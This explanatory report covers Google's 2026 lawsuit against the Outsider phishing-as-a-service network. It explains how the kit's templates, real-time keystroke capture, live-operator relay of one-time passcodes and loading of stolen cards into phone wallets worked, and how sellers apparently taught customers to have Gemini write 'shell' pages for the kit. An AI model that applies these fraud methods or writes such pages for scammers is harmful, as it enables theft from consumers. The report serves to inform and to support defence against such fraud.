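# Google's lawsuit against the Outsider phishing network and its use of Gemini

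## What Google alleged on 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Google sued 25 unnamed defendants in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. Google alleged that the defendants, whom it places in China, built and sold software called Outsider. The software lets people who cannot program put up fake copies of well-known websites and collect the card numbers and passwords that visitors type into them. Google also alleged that the sellers taught their customers to make more fake sites with Gemini, Google's own AI model. The same day the FBI announced that it had seized web domains and money belonging to the operation. Outsider was still producing new pages after the disruption, as Mascellino reported that September in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (2026).

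In Google v. Does 1-25, No. 1:26-cv-04982, Google sued under RICO, the 1970 federal racketeering law that lets private parties sue over a pattern of crimes by an enterprise, and the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. It asked the court to block the software and award damages, without naming a sum, according to Brittain's Reuters story, *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit*. Google called the suit its first against people who allegedly misused Gemini to scam US consumers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026).

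Google is the plaintiff, owns some of the brands that the fake sites copied, and makes the AI model that the sellers allegedly recommended. Google alleged that Outsider also saved stolen data at one point to Google Drive accounts, which the company later found and blocked. A good part of the complaint concerns harm to Google and its trademarks rather than to the people who lost money, since a private plaintiff under either law has to show an injury of its own.

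### How a fake toll text works

Suppose a driver gets a text message that seems to come from E-ZPass, New York's electronic toll system. It warns of an unpaid toll and a coming fine, and links to a payment page. The page is fake, but it has the right logo and colours, with boxes for a name, an address and a card number. Once the driver fills them in, whoever put up the page has the card details. The thief may then use the page to request a one-time passcode, the short-lived code that a bank sends its customer to confirm a payment, and use it to get past the bank's check.

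This is phishing, which means tricking people into giving passwords, card numbers or codes to someone posing as a trusted body. Phishing by text message is also called smishing, from SMS, the technical term for an ordinary text. Besides unpaid tolls, Google's complaint covers stories about missed packages, parking violations, trouble with a brokerage account and rewards from a mobile carrier, according to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*. Fake toll texts have driven a wave of fraud over the past two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*. They are easy to believe because many people have driven on a toll road recently and can't say for certain that they paid.

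A phishing kit is ready-made software for building a fake website, such as a false E-ZPass page, putting it online and capturing what visitors type. Kits come with templates, pre-built fake websites that each imitate one brand or agency, and Outsider had more than 290 of them. Phishing-as-a-service means renting out such a kit, with hosting and support, by subscription, and Outsider cost as little as $88 a week. Customers need no technical skill, and Google's lawyers called the product "phishing-for-dummies" in the complaint.

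Because the kit is rented, its programmers may never meet the people who use it to text drivers, or know who those drivers are. Google's lawsuit uses the name "Outsider Enterprise" for everyone who built, sold or used the Outsider kit. The name has a legal purpose, or is at least legally convenient, because a RICO plaintiff has to identify an enterprise. When Google writes that the Enterprise sent a certain number of texts, the senders may be paying customers rather than the people who made the kit.

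As part of its case, Google would have to prove how closely these people are connected. According to CyberScoop, Google told the court that several cybercrime groups support the operation, in different roles and with overlapping infrastructure. That could describe either one organisation with departments or a market in which separate businesses buy from each other.

### Who is involved

- Google is the only plaintiff. Its general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, announced the suit in a blog post on the day of the filing.
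- The 25 Doe defendants are the people Google is suing. "Doe" is a placeholder that American courts accept when a plaintiff does not know a name. Google identifies most of them by their handles on the messaging app Telegram, as Yona explains in *Google Turns To RICO in Battle Against 'Outsider Enterprise' Cybercriminals* (2026).
- The FBI carried out the seizures, which it called Operation Ghost Hook. Brett Leatherman, an assistant director who heads its Cyber Division, spoke for it.
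- Black Lotus Labs is the security research team of Lumen Technologies, an American network company. It worked with the FBI and Google on the disruption, according to ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team.
- AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon are the three big US mobile carriers. They can stop a scam text before it reaches a phone.

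Brittain could not identify Outsider's makers or reach them for comment, and had no defence lawyer to name. So the public account of the case on 12 June came almost entirely from Google and the FBI, which were working together.

### The lawsuit, the seizures and the blocked texts

In *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, the Google blog post that accompanied the suit, DeLaine Prado wrote that the company was filing a lawsuit, that the FBI "will be taking law enforcement actions", and that Google would continue to work with the carriers to block the texts. News reports often treated these three separate actions as one.

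The lawsuit is a civil case, so Google can ask a judge for orders and money but cannot arrest anyone or take a server by force. It can show a court order to the firms whose services the defendants rely on. According to The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026), Google wanted a restraining order as a legal basis for companies and law enforcement to shut the network down, for instance by seizing domains or freezing accounts. *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, supported the suit but expressed doubt that it would have any effect. DeLaine Prado conceded in the blog post that litigation alone would not end the problem.

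The FBI carried out the seizures. American investigators normally seize domains and money under a warrant, which they get from a judge without a civil plaintiff's help. According to CyberScoop, the seizures included the domains of Outsider's main administrative servers, a Shopify storefront, roughly $100,000 from payment wallets and thousands of domains registered through US providers. CyberScoop listed no arrests.

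A carrier can filter spam on its own network, so it needs neither a lawsuit nor a warrant to block texts. The blocking also appears to have begun before 12 June, since Google promised to "continue" it. Google printed a statement from each of the three carriers under its blog post. All three praised cooperation against fraud in general terms, and none named Outsider. They may have blocked Outsider texts, but their statements are poor evidence that they had done something special about this network.

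Some press reports merge the actions, which is understandable because they were all announced on the same day. The Washington Examiner's headline describes a "joint crackdown" by Google, the FBI and the telecom giants, which is loose but defensible. Tom's Hardware goes further in its opening sentence, saying that the FBI, Google and Lumen all seized servers and all started a civil suit.

The Decoder's headline wrongly called the case Google's "first joint lawsuit with FBI". Google is the only plaintiff named in the caption, Google v. Does 1-25, and the only lawyers Brittain lists for that side are two from King & Spalding, a private firm representing Google. If the federal government had joined, the caption would also name the United States or one of its agencies, normally represented by government lawyers. The article itself correctly reports that DeLaine Prado called this the first lawsuit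 in which Google is working alongside the FBI and the carriers. Digital Today, a Korean outlet that relayed the New York Times's report, also correctly said that Google filed the complaint and is coordinating with the others.

Mistaking Google's lawsuit for an FBI case matters because the suit and the FBI's domain seizures can succeed or fail separately. If a judge dismissed the suit, the FBI would not have to return the domains for that reason. The seizures also do not settle whether anyone infringed Google's trademarks, or whether 25 people behind Telegram handles form an enterprise under RICO. Readers who make this mistake may also expect prison sentences, which a civil suit cannot impose.

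### Where each claim comes from

Statements about Outsider come mainly from Google's complaint, Google's blog post and the FBI's announcements. These sources differ in what they cover and in how carefully they had to be written.

The complaint is the most detailed source. In it, Google alleged that the sellers encourage scammers to use "AI platforms, such as Google's Gemini" to write the code for their fake sites, and included screenshots from tutorial videos. The kit's price, the number of templates and the account of the Telegram channels also come from the complaint.

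The blog post is shorter and vaguer. In it, DeLaine Prado described an "AI-powered cybercrime network", but as 9to5Google's *Google sues cybercrime network that used Gemini for financial scams* points out, the post never explicitly mentions Gemini, so it is the wrong document to cite for the Gemini allegation. Google may have preferred not to advertise the misuse of its product to a general audience.

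The FBI made its claims in a LinkedIn post and in comments from officials. It dated Outsider to July 2023 and counted victims in 55 countries. It said little about AI. Leatherman described a general trend, saying that "criminals increasingly use AI to make fraud like this more convincing", but in that statement he did not mention Gemini or say how much of Outsider's fraud depended on AI. This is easy to miss because accounts of the FBI's operation soon repeated the phrase "AI-powered" from Google's post. ThaiCERT, for example, used it in a headline about the FBI. CyberScoop was more careful and attributed the description to Google.

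Google put the losses in the millions of dollars, while its partner, the FBI, put them at $1.9 billion the same day. SecurityWeek's *FBI, Google Dismantle ‘Outsider Enterprise’ Phishing Service* correctly attributes the $1.9 billion to the FBI and the counts of fake sites and texts to Google, and neither set of figures confirms the other.

The FBI says Outsider has been active since 2023, while Google alleged that the group released the current version in July 2025 and has updated it at least 75 times since. These dates probably don't conflict, because the 2025 release could have replaced an older version.

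The complaint deserves somewhat more trust than a press statement. A lawyer who signs a complaint in federal court vouches, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation, and a judge can punish a lawyer who signs carelessly. No such rule covers a blog or LinkedIn post. Still, a complaint is one side's account. Google chose the screenshots, did the counting and defined the "Enterprise", and on 12 June nobody had cross-examined a witness or put in evidence for the other side. The FBI's claims had not been tested at trial either. A judge who signs a seizure warrant hears only from the government and decides only whether there is probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

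On Friday 26 June, a federal judge in New York ruled on part of this, barring the group from having its members use Gemini and other AI tools for scam texts, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. The judge found that Google had shown that the enterprise "threatened the security of the internet". This court finding carries more weight than anything Google or the FBI had said two weeks before, but it came long before any trial. At such an early stage, a judge generally asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win and leaves the final decision on the facts for later.

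## How the Outsider service worked

Customers could buy Outsider through a bot, an automated Telegram account that took orders and answered common questions. A licence cost $88 for a week or $200 for a month, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. It included a library of fake websites, a control panel for running them and access to a private group chat with other buyers.

Group-IB, a Singapore-based security firm, gives the fullest account of the kit apart from Google's complaint. Its researchers took apart live Outsider pages and followed the sales channels. They say a person who goes by ChenLun ran the service under the Chinese name 局外人, which means "outsider". According to the Washington Examiner, the complaint attributes the current version to a group of developers and links them to a Telegram account under a name other than ChenLun. ChenLun may be one of those developers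 or the only one, and neither Google nor Group-IB gives a real name.

### The business on Telegram

ChenLun had a channel for announcing updates, a public group for general discussion, a closed group for paying customers, and the bot. According to Group-IB, the main Outsider group on Telegram had more than 5,000 ordinary subscribers and more than 230 active users who had bought the kit before it went down, so about one member in twenty was a customer. The rest may have been curious or undecided, and some were presumably researchers.

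If 230 customers each paid the monthly price of $200, the kit would have earned roughly $46,000 a month, or $550,000 a year. If they all paid by the week, it would have earned about $88,000 a month, because weekly licences average $381 a month per customer.

The estimate is shaky. Group-IB counted the users of one chat group at one time, and does not explain whether "active" means a current licence or just recent activity. Some buyers may never have joined the group, and several people may have shared a licence. The estimate also excludes any other income ChenLun had and the cost of the servers. The FBI seized about $100,000 from Outsider's payment wallets, which would be roughly two months of subscriptions and so gives the estimate a little support. But nobody outside the operation knows how often the owners emptied those wallets.

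Even the higher estimate is a tiny fraction of the $1.9 billion in losses that the FBI attributes to the kit. If the FBI's figure is roughly right, the sellers got very little of that money through subscriptions.

Renting the kit out instead of selling it once makes sense because it changed so often. Google counted 75 or more updates since July 2025, an average of one every four or five days. It alleged that some of them were meant to keep ahead of fraud detection, so an old copy would presumably have become less useful quickly. The weekly price also let beginners try the kit cheaply, though anyone who paid weekly for a month spent nearly twice as much as a monthly subscriber.

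Little of this was secret. Google wrote in the complaint that the group coordinates "in open and largely uncoded discussions on Telegram", according to TechCrunch's *Chinese cybercrime operation that used AI* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) describes the same openness among a dozen Chinese-language phishing services, whose sellers advertise on Telegram and post photos of their luxurious lives. The report does not name Outsider, and it is not independent support for the complaint, because a Google research team published it less than three weeks before the suit. Group-IB saw the openness for itself, and its pictures of the control panel come from demonstrations that ChenLun posted to attract buyers.

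### The templates and the control panel

In its complaint, Google counted more than 290 templates. Group-IB counted 267 and said the number was growing, and an undated demonstration by ChenLun had 220 to choose from. These figures are probably consistent, since ChenLun seems to have kept adding templates and Google and Group-IB may have counted on different days.

Group-IB found the templates sorted by pretext: brokerage accounts, expiring reward points, parcels, fines, road tolls and Apple accounts. The complaint's examples include imitations of state motor-vehicle departments, the US Postal Service and New York's city government. Outsider also had plug-ins for online shops that run on Shopify or WordPress, two common systems for building websites. These let an Outsider customer collect card details at checkout without needing a pretext such as a toll or parcel.

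Each template is a series of pages, and Group-IB found the same order in all of them. The victim first sees an alarming or tempting notice, then forms for personal and card details, and finally pages for any code or PIN their bank might require. Some templates include fake versions of the online payment services PayPal and Klarna. A subscriber who had run a fake parcel site therefore already knew how to run a fake toll site. Group-IB reads this uniformity as a deliberate effort to help beginners, which is plausible, though programmers also reuse their own work to save time.

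The control panel resembled the back office of an online shop. Its home page showed the day's visits, the number of cards stolen that day and in total, and a world map of victims. Subscribers could change a page without writing code, such as to update the prizes on a fake rewards site, using an editor with a live preview. If the library didn't have the site they wanted, they could import one made elsewhere, including with Gemini. The panel also kept the stolen data in one place and could play a spoken alert when a victim entered an address or card details.

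ChenLun's demonstrations were advertising and may have exaggerated how well some of the lesser features worked. The general picture is still fairly solid, because Group-IB also examined the scripts inside working Outsider pages, including the one behind the fake Singapore site described below. Those scripts pass on what a victim types as they type it, which is the panel's most important function.

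### Who did what

The Hacker News lists the five groups that Google alleged worked together around the kit:

- The Developer Group supplies the software and the templates.
- The Data Broker Group supplies lists of people to target. TechCrunch adds that the lists draw on public records, social media and data breaches.
- The Spammer Group provides the means to send texts in bulk, including banks of smartphones, SIM cards and modems.
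- The Theft Group helps turn stolen cards and passwords into money, and launders it.
- The Telegram Group helps the others to work together and recruits new members.

The list has no separate entry for the ordinary subscriber, who puts up the fake site and needs help from the other groups. Few people can write phishing software, find phone numbers, run racks of phones and launder money. Because subscribers could find someone on Telegram to do each of these jobs, a newcomer willing to commit fraud needed some money but not the skills. Google wrote in its complaint that buyers could "meet other members of the Enterprise who are proficient in other areas", and it treats these introductions as part of what Outsider sold.

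The $88 subscription paid for the fake website and the panel, so subscribers didn't have to do the programming, but someone still had to run the phones. A subscriber who lacked a list of phone numbers, a way to send thousands of texts or a way to use stolen cards had to get these too, so $88 was not the full price of a scam. The prices of those services are not part of the public account of the case.

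Research on a rival kit supports the idea of a market. In *More Than Meets the YY*, McNamara and Sloane examined YYlaiyu, another Chinese-language phishing service, and found separate specialists in sending texts, building kits, using stolen cards, teaching beginners and managing the online marketplaces. They believe these people share a subculture, with its own influencers and trends, but do not all belong to one organised group.

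According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the kit sellers it studied typically offer other services too, including personal data, domain registration, servers, bulk messaging and money laundering, and some trade in stolen cards. Even so, a business that rents out racks of phones might work for Outsider's subscribers one week and a competitor's the next, in which case it would be odd to call it a branch of either. It is unclear from accounts of the complaint how many of Outsider's suppliers worked only for Outsider. If most of them did, Google's case for calling the network a single "Enterprise" would be much stronger.

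### One scam, from the text to the exit

Three weeks after the FBI announced its operation against Outsider, Group-IB's own team received one of the texts, which allowed the company to follow a whole scam. The sender posed as Singapore's Land Transport Authority, which registers the country's vehicles, warned of a pending "data synchronization" and demanded action by the end of the day. Because iPhones can block links from unknown senders, the scammers included instructions for getting around the block. An official agency has no reason to ask for this, so such instructions are a good sign of fraud.

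A driver who followed the link reached a copy of the agency's website, with boxes for a vehicle registration number and a phone number. It looked like a login page, but Group-IB found that it only collected the answers and did not check who the visitor was. According to Group-IB, the scammers wanted the phone number to steal text-message codes later. A phone number alone does not let the scammers read the driver's texts, so its main use may have been to make the later request for a code more convincing.

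After opening the link and filling in a form, the driver sees a notice of an unpaid fee, with a threat of further penalties. This is the first demand for money, because the original text was about data. The driver then sees a card form, followed by a screen that looks like an ordinary payment service. The scam is automatic until this point, when the person at the control panel, whom Group-IB calls the operator, can choose what the driver sees next. The operator can request a code from a text or an email, a PIN, or approval in a banking app, depending on what the driver's bank is likely to require.

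The operator can also send the driver back to the card form. Outsider has a setting that falsely rejects the first card, so that the driver enters another and the operator gets the details of both.

At the end, the driver lands on the real website of a well-known organisation. Group-IB thinks this is meant to make the process look like a minor glitch. It may also give the scammers more time, since a driver who blames a glitch has no reason to call the bank.

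Outsider's pages send each entry to the control panel as the victim types, whereas most payment forms keep the details in the browser until the customer submits them. People who become suspicious at the card form and close the page have therefore already sent whatever they typed. Group-IB and others call this keylogging, though it captures only what someone types into the fake site, not what they type elsewhere on the phone. Anyone who has typed a full card number into such a page should treat the card as stolen, even if they never pressed "pay".

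### Why a live operator defeats one-time passcodes

One-time passcodes expire within minutes, so a thief who waits until evening to look through the day's stolen details can't use the codes.

Outsider gets around this by having an operator at the control panel while the victim is still on the fake site. When the driver types in a card number, the operator sees it and immediately tries to use the card on another device. The driver's bank responds by texting the driver a code. The operator then displays a page asking for that code. The driver, who thinks they are paying a fine, types it in, and the operator enters it on the other device before it expires. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes this sequence as common to the Chinese-language services it studied.

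The bank's message in this case is genuine, and it arrives just when the driver expects one. The transaction also looks normal to the bank because the card and the code are both correct. The code proves that somebody has access to the driver's messages, but not that the driver has understood what the code is for.

The same trick works on accounts. ChatAI's *Google Sues Chinese Phishing Group for Using Gemini AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the trade site GovInfoSecurity, says the complaint describes attackers who log in to the real service with a stolen password, which triggers a code, and then ask the victim for the code. This source is weak, but it agrees with better ones. CyberScoop quotes the complaint as saying Outsider can request "SMS, PIN, email and app verification", and Group-IB found the pages for each. App approval involves no code, so the operator presumably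 needs the victim to open the real banking app and approve a request the operator started.

An operator has to be watching the panel when a victim arrives, which is probably why it has spoken alerts. McNamara and Sloane found that YYlaiyu's users can take their fake pages offline while nobody is at the panel, so that victims don't enter details that no one is there to use. A subscriber can text thousands of people at once but can handle only a limited number of passcodes in an evening. Outsider still records the card numbers of victims the subscriber can't get to, but these are worth less without a passcode.

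Group-IB calls Outsider an "adversary-in-the-middle" kit. By Group-IB's own strict definition, such a kit automatically relays everything between the victim and the real website, so the attacker also gets the login session. The Singapore scam does not quite fit that definition, because the fake page never logged the driver in to the real agency and a human operator chose which verification page came next. The label reasonably describes the effect on the victim, but it may suggest more automation than Group-IB demonstrated in that case.

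Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends security keys as a partial defense. These are physical devices or built-in phone features that confirm a login only on the genuine website, so the victim has no code to give away. The group concedes that a key cannot stop someone from typing a card number into a fake toll page, and it wants banks to make stricter checks when somebody adds a card to a phone.

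### How stolen cards become money

A thief with a card number and one passcode can make one purchase, but loading the card into a phone wallet, such as Apple's or Google's, is usually worth more. The bank normally checks with the cardholder before a new phone can use the card, often by sending a one-time passcode. If the victim types that passcode into the fake site, the thief can use it to finish adding the card to their own phone.

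The phone then holds a token, which shops accept in place of the card number. Later payments generally depend on unlocking the phone, which belongs to the thief, so a single passcode can allow many purchases before the bank or the cardholder notices. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that the services it studied have shifted towards this method, and that thieves use the loaded cards for expensive purchases, contactless payments and cash withdrawals.

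McNamara and Sloane describe several ways Chinese-language phishers get money out of such phones. Some charge the cards on payment terminals they control, and some buy gift cards for luxury shops and resell them. Others relay the contactless signal to a phone elsewhere or sell the loaded phones. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Lighthouse, the phishing kit that Google sued over in November 2025, also helped scammers load stolen card data into Apple and Google wallets.

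The evidence for Outsider itself is thinner. According to ChatAI's summary, the complaint alleges digital wallet fraud. TechCrunch reproduced better evidence from the court file, a screenshot of a Telegram message in which somebody advertises stolen digital cards on several mobile phones. If the screenshot is genuine, people in the network that Google describes were selling cards already loaded onto phones. It does not prove that those cards came from Outsider's fake sites, and one advertisement doesn't show how common the practice was.

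Group-IB followed the stolen data only as far as the control panel. It showed that Outsider collects the card details and fresh passcode a thief needs to load a wallet, but not what subscribers did with them. Wallet loading is well documented for similar kits, but for Outsider it is an allegation with some support. The allegation is believable because Outsider's subscribers worked in the same trade as the users of those kits, and it would be surprising if they had ignored the trade's most profitable method.

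Some subscribers may not have used the cards themselves. According to the Washington Examiner, members allegedly sold access to victims' data on Telegram. A subscriber who did this would make less money but leave the riskier step of using the cards to the buyer.

Thieves use stolen brokerage logins differently, in a scheme that McNamara and Sloane call "ramp and dump". They first buy shares in a company, then break into other people's brokerage accounts and use the money there to buy more of the same shares. When the price rises, the thieves sell their own. According to ChatAI, Google made a similar allegation about accounts stolen through Outsider, and the kit's brokerage templates would fit it. The scheme doesn't require a suspicious transfer out of the victim's account, which is left holding overpriced shares. Other investors who bought at the inflated price can also lose money, even if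 they never received a phishing text.

### Where the fake sites were hosted

Every fake site needs a domain, a server for its pages and a connection to the control panel. According to CyberScoop, the FBI said Outsider provided hosted infrastructure along with the kits, so subscribers did not have to arrange everything themselves.

ThreatCluster's *Dismantling of The Outsider Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (2026), summarising research by Tapetum Labs, reports that some of the servers belonged to Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, and sat behind Cloudflare, an American one. Cloudflare passes traffic between visitors and websites, and many ordinary sites use it for speed and protection. It also means that an investigator who looks up a site's address finds Cloudflare rather than the server behind it. Both companies have huge numbers of customers, and the summary does not suggest that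 either knew what these ones were doing. Many of the domains were close misspellings of real names.

Tapetum Labs also found that part of Outsider's back end was leaking data, including victims' internet addresses and the status of their payments. The research covered 1,017 domains. Many sites exposed the same kind of data, which suggests that they reported to a shared system, although separate copies of the same faulty software could also have leaked it. If ChenLun ran a shared system, ChenLun could probably see the cards that subscribers were stealing, and would find it hard to claim to have only sold software.

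The complaint also alleges that the defendants used Google's own services, but reports differ on how. TechCrunch says they allegedly used Google Drive and Google Cloud to host the phishing sites, while the Washington Examiner mentions Drive only as a backup for stolen data. Both could be partly right, because Google Cloud rents out servers that can host a website, whereas Drive stores files and is much better suited to backups. TechCrunch may have lumped the two together. Neither outlet says how many of the sites ran on Google's servers or how long the stolen data stayed in Drive.

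## What Gemini was used for

The defendants allegedly exploited Gemini as well as Google's storage. Google alleged that the sellers of the Outsider kit gave customers written instructions and tutorial videos on using Gemini and other AI tools to write web pages, which customers could then load into the kit. In the complaint, Google called such a page a "shell website", according to The Hacker News. A shell looks like a website but does not send a visitor's card number to a thief until Outsider adds that function. The requests in the tutorials looked like ordinary coding work, according to Tom's Hardware.

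Google's best evidence is the screenshots from those videos. According to the Washington Examiner, they show scammers asking Gemini for a page and then importing the code into the kit. If the screenshots are genuine, the sellers did teach this method, and Gemini apparently complied at least once. The screenshots don't show how many customers did the same. Google says only that the sellers "encourage" scammers to use AI and that members "can" use it to write code, which could both be true even if only a handful of customers had ever tried.

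The complaint alleges that members can "create convincing duplicates of virtually any legitimate website in minutes". The screenshots only partly support this, because the page in the tutorial was generic rather than a copy of a particular company's site. The claim is still believable, since current AI models write simple web pages easily and a customer could adjust the result in Outsider's own editor.

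Nobody outside Google has confirmed the Gemini allegation, as The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini* notes. It would be an awkward claim for Google to invent, since the company is admitting that its own product helped criminals. But the admission is also somewhat useful to Google, which is campaigning for new laws against AI-assisted scams. Google's blog post left Gemini out, though probably not to keep the misuse quiet, since the company named Gemini in a post on X the same day, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Takes Legal Action Against Chinese Hackers Accused Of Weaponising Gemini AI*.

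### The parts that needed no AI

According to the FBI, Outsider had been in use since July 2023. Its templates, bulk texting and live theft of passcodes did not depend on AI, so customers could have run a complete scam, such as texting drivers about a fake E-ZPass page, even if every AI company had blocked them from the start.

Many programmers used AI by 2026, and the developers may have used it themselves to write templates or some of their 75 updates, but there is no public evidence either way. The complaint's allegation is about what the sellers taught their customers.

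AI was most useful to customers when the template library lacked the site they wanted. A scammer imitating a small credit union or one county's parking office, for example, could use AI to get a usable page the same afternoon instead of waiting for the developers to add a template, paying a programmer or learning to build the page. Tom's Hardware adds that imported pages multiplied the variations available from the 290 templates, which might help a scam keep working after people had started to recognise it.

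### Reports that credit Gemini with too much

In its blog post, Google connected 9,000 fake websites to the group as a whole. It did not say how many contained code written by AI, and most could have come from the template library. Digital Today wrote that the group used Gemini to mass-produce fake websites and gave the 9,000 figure in the next sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that Gemini had made them all, which Google did not allege.

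GigaLaw's *Google Sues Chinese Group for Using Its AI Tools* gives the only published figure for Gemini's share. It reports that, according to the lawsuit, the group used Gemini to create "hundreds of fake websites" imitating Google, YouTube, the Postal Service and E-ZPass. If that were right, Gemini would account for between 2% and 10% of the 9,000.

The figure is doubtful. Outsider already had templates for the Postal Service and E-ZPass, so customers had little reason to ask Gemini for those. Brittain also wrote "hundreds", but he was referring to the trusted websites that the kit itself imitates, and he mentioned the AI instructions as an addition. GigaLaw's item may have mistakenly applied the number of templates to Gemini. It is safer to treat the number of Gemini-made sites as unknown.

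Other reports say scammers used AI to create the text messages. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) makes this claim in its headline, but the article, from Bloomberg, says that scammers encouraged one another to use Gemini for website code. The Next Web's subheading similarly refers to AI-crafted lures, but its article is about AI-written sites. OECD's *Google Sues Chinese Cybercrime Group for Using Gemini AI in Large-Scale Scams* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, also says the group used AI to create messages.

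Google is partly to blame for the confusion about Gemini's role. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the company said the operation used Gemini "to help generate fraudulent phishing pages and deploy massive SMS phishing" attacks. That could mean Gemini helped with the texts, or only with the pages they linked to. The passages that reporters quote from the complaint support the second reading. A scammer also has little need for AI to write the texts, because a toll text is a few sentences long and the same one can go to thousands of people.

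*Google Joins the Fight Against Fraud*, a note by the law firm Baird Holm, says that Lighthouse, the kit in Google's earlier suit, used Gemini to create about 200,000 fraudulent websites in 20 days. The firm probably mixed up the two complaints. Google said the Outsider suit was its first over the misuse of Gemini for scams against US consumers, and The Next Web also treats the use of generative AI as what distinguishes Outsider from Lighthouse.

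eWeek's *Google Lawsuit* describes Gemini as playing "a supporting role", which fits the allegations better than most of the headlines do.

### Why the requests are hard to catch

A web page with a simple form is harmless in itself. Shops, charities, schools and hobbyists all need such pages, and writing them is routine work for a coding assistant. The page becomes part of a fraud when somebody puts it online under a false name, connects it to a phishing kit and sends the link to strangers. These steps come after the AI model has generated the page, and the person requesting it doesn't have to mention them.

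A provider such as Google could try to judge each request by itself. Some requests look suspicious, such as one for a copy of a named bank's login page that forwards passwords to a stranger, though the person asking might work for the bank or train its staff to recognise phishing. A request for a plain page gives a filter much less evidence.

Because honest requests are so much more common, even a good filter would mostly stop honest people. Suppose ten million people ask for a simple page with a form, and 100 of them are scammers. A filter that catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would stop 90 scammers and about 100,000 honest users. These numbers are invented, but most realistic ones would also give a bad ratio. The scammers who were stopped could then rephrase the request, try another company's model or go back to the templates.

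An account's history contains more information than a single request. Someone who asks for a parcel page, a toll page and a rewards page in several languages within a week looks more suspicious than someone who asks for only one of them. Tutorials may also make scammers easier to detect, because people who follow the same lesson tend to make similar requests. Once Google had seen the videos, it could have searched for accounts that followed their instructions. But a customer who needed only one page would leave almost no history, and a banned customer could open another account. Searching old conversations also means examining many innocent ones, which intrudes on users' privacy.

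Someone who follows the Outsider tutorials does not need to reveal their purpose to Gemini, whereas some other people who misuse chatbots have made theirs clear in their prompts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts in June 2026 for covert political campaigns that it traced to China. Some of those users told the model not to depict Xi Jinping in their cartoons, and one called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated fake commenters.

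The fraud is easiest to detect outside Gemini. A copy of the E-ZPass website at an address that does not belong to E-ZPass is suspicious no matter who wrote the code. Android users reported about 55,000 of the texts in two weeks of May. Group-IB found that Outsider's pages share distinctive file names and settings, which researchers can use to recognise the kit. A page written by Gemini presumably acquires these too once a customer loads it into Outsider, since it relies on the kit's scripts to steal anything.

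Google is better placed than most AI companies to use this outside evidence because it also runs Android's messaging app and Safe Browsing, a service that warns people about dangerous websites. A company that offers only a chatbot might never see the finished scam. Google would still have to trace a fake site back to the Gemini account used to create it, perhaps by comparing the site's code with what Gemini had produced. That is possible in principle, but harder if the customer or the kit has changed the code. The evidence that reporters describe from the complaint came from the sellers' own videos, not from an alert in Gemini.

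Closing the account also doesn't disable a page that already exists, because an Outsider customer needs Gemini only once, to create it. The Next Web mentions PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that the security firm ESET identified in February 2026. By contrast, PromptSpy contacts Gemini while it runs to navigate the victim's phone, so Google can interrupt it by cutting off access.

### The safeguards Google says it added

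After it recognised the misuse, Google added safeguards and AI-powered detection systems, according to Yona. Some of these measures are meant to prevent similar misuse, presumably of Gemini, and others to block malicious messages before they reach people. Blocking messages may well reduce fraud, but it doesn't stop Gemini from writing pages. Yona doesn't say what changed in the model, when it changed or how well the changes work.

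Google's general reports on AI misuse are a little more specific. In two of them, Google says in almost the same words that it disables the accounts and projects of bad actors and uses what it learns to strengthen both the model and its classifiers, the programs that sort suspicious activity from ordinary use. In a third, Google names disabling malicious accounts as its remedy for abuse of Gemini. These statements describe its standing policy and are not evidence of a particular fix for Outsider.

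Banning accounts is a sensible policy because Google can tell little from a single request. A ban lets Google act on everything it knows about a user, including what it learned elsewhere, without refusing everyone's requests for web pages. The weakness is that Google has to identify the user first. People outside Google could judge the new safeguards if it published how many accounts it had closed over the Outsider tutorials, or whether requests like those in the videos still succeed.

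Law360 reported that a court order on 26 June barred the use of Gemini for the scams. The order gives Google no new way to identify group members among its users.

### AI in other phishing kits

Outsider's sellers sent their customers to Gemini, but some competitors have built AI into their phishing kits. The best-known example is Darcula, another Chinese-language phishing service, which added generative AI features in 2025. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, Darcula users can supply the address of a real website, and the service generates a copy of its text, layout and images. Users no longer depend on fixed templates or have to paste code between programs.

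Security software often recognises a phishing page by features it shares with known ones. The group says AI is also making this method increasingly ineffective, because pages generated individually have less in common. It gives no figures for how many more Darcula pages escape detection. Group-IB's experience with Outsider suggests the problem has a limit, since pages that look entirely different to a visitor can still share the same underlying technology.

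AI generation also helps with language. Older kits often had poor translations, and the Google researchers say the services they studied now offer localised pages for many countries. This probably matters more for a Chinese-speaking scammer targeting Japan or Norway than for one imitating an American toll agency, because good English templates were already easy to get.

Some of these features are less impressive than advertised. SecurityWeek's *New Bluekit Phishing Kit Features AI Assistant* describes a kit under development with more than 40 templates, voice cloning and an AI assistant. The security firm Varonis examined the kit and found that the assistant produced campaign outlines rather than finished scams, according to a summary on daily.dev. An AI label can help sell a phishing kit, so the inclusion of an AI feature doesn't show that customers get much from it.

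### What experiments have measured

Researchers have tested AI-written phishing on people, mostly by email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups. Of those sent generic phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for personalised emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for emails that the AI wrote with some human help.

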